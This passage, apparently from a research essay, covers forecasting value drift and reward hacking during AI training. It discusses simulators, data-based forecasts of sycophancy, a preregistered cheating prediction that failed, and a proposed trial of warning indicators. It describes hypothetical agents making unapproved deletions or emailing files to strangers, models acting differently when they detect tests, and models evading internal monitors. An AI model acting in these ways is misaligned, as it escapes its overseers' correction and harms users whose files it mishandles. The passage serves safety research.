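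Deng and colleagues built a simulator that accounts for the training process. For each task, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a cheat and anything else, then updates them according to which answers earn rewards. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict the results of eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator needs reference runs from the same tasks and a loophole that the researchers can already detect.

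It may also be possible to forecast a change by reading the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning a model on a particular dataset would increase a specific fault, such as sycophancy. An AI system read the data and rated how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour, and a simple formula combined this rating with past results. On stronger models and new datasets, this method scored 0.80 on the same scale as Abahana's predictor, while leading models that made the forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The file agent's developer could use such a forecast to hold back a batch of feedback before training on it. However, the study measured faults using multiple-choice questions, and removing the flagged data had little clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

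### Unknown decisions and models that notice tests

Nobody can list every decision that a general-purpose agent will face. The 3/n rule and Jones and colleagues' forecasts apply only to requests like those in the test, and a boundary test covers only the features its designer thought to vary. Zhang and colleagues found signs that fine-tuning misaligns a model more on some questions than on others, so a stable margin on one decision is limited evidence about another. The file agent might still ask before deleting files but start emailing them to strangers. Regularly adding real requests to the test set would reduce this problem but not solve it.

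Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Replaying real jobs on a copy of the file system would make the test harder to recognise. Internal measurements might also help, but Barez and colleagues caution that capable models could learn to represent information in ways that evade such measurements.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers have rarely tested an indicator on changes that hadn't happened yet. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did. The researchers used a measurement at the starting checkpoint to predict whether cheating would die out or persist, and fixed the thresholds beforehand. In one extended run, they predicted a cheating rate below 10%, but it rose to 40.5%. If they hadn't recorded the prediction, they could easily have adjusted the threshold afterwards and counted the run as a success.

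### How a prospective trial could work

A trial of warning signs for value drift could follow the same principle. Suppose the developer of the file agent wants to know whether a shrinking margin on boundary dilemmas gives useful warning. The trial might run like this:

1. The developer publishes the indicator, the alarm level and the exact behaviour to predict. For example, the alarm sounds when the average margin has halved, and the event is a rate of unapproved deletions above 20% at two checkpoints in a row.
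2. The developer makes 40 copies of the agent and assigns them at random. Twenty learn from feedback that favours finishing over asking, and 20 learn from the same amount of neutral feedback.
3. One team measures the indicator after every update. A second team, which doesn't see those results, measures behaviour on realistic jobs.
4. An alarm counts as a hit only if it comes at least 20 updates before the event, or about four days at Composer's pace. A later alarm counts as a miss, and an alarm in a run without the event counts as false.

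A gradual change has no obvious starting point, so the event needs a careful definition. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance and reported the range of starting dates they produced. Five of its authors then checked the dates without seeing which were which. If an indicator gives warning under only one of the 12 definitions, its success may be an accident of that definition.

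The trial should also test several forms of drift. Some copies could receive small weight updates at different speeds, while others accumulate notes and then condense them into a rule. An indicator such as critical slowing down might work for the first group and fail for the second. The trial should compare every indicator with a simple forecast based on the past rate of violations, since there is little reason to use internal monitoring if it gives no earlier warning than counting violations.

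Suppose all 20 copies with biased feedback eventually stop asking, and the alarm gives enough notice in 15 of them. The hit rate is 75%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%. If none of the 20 neutral copies sets off the alarm, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. To show it is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 neutral runs without an alarm. A trial of that size is feasible on small models, since Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on such models in about 9,000 hours of GPU time. The developer would still need to test the alarm level from that trial on the larger model it plans to release.
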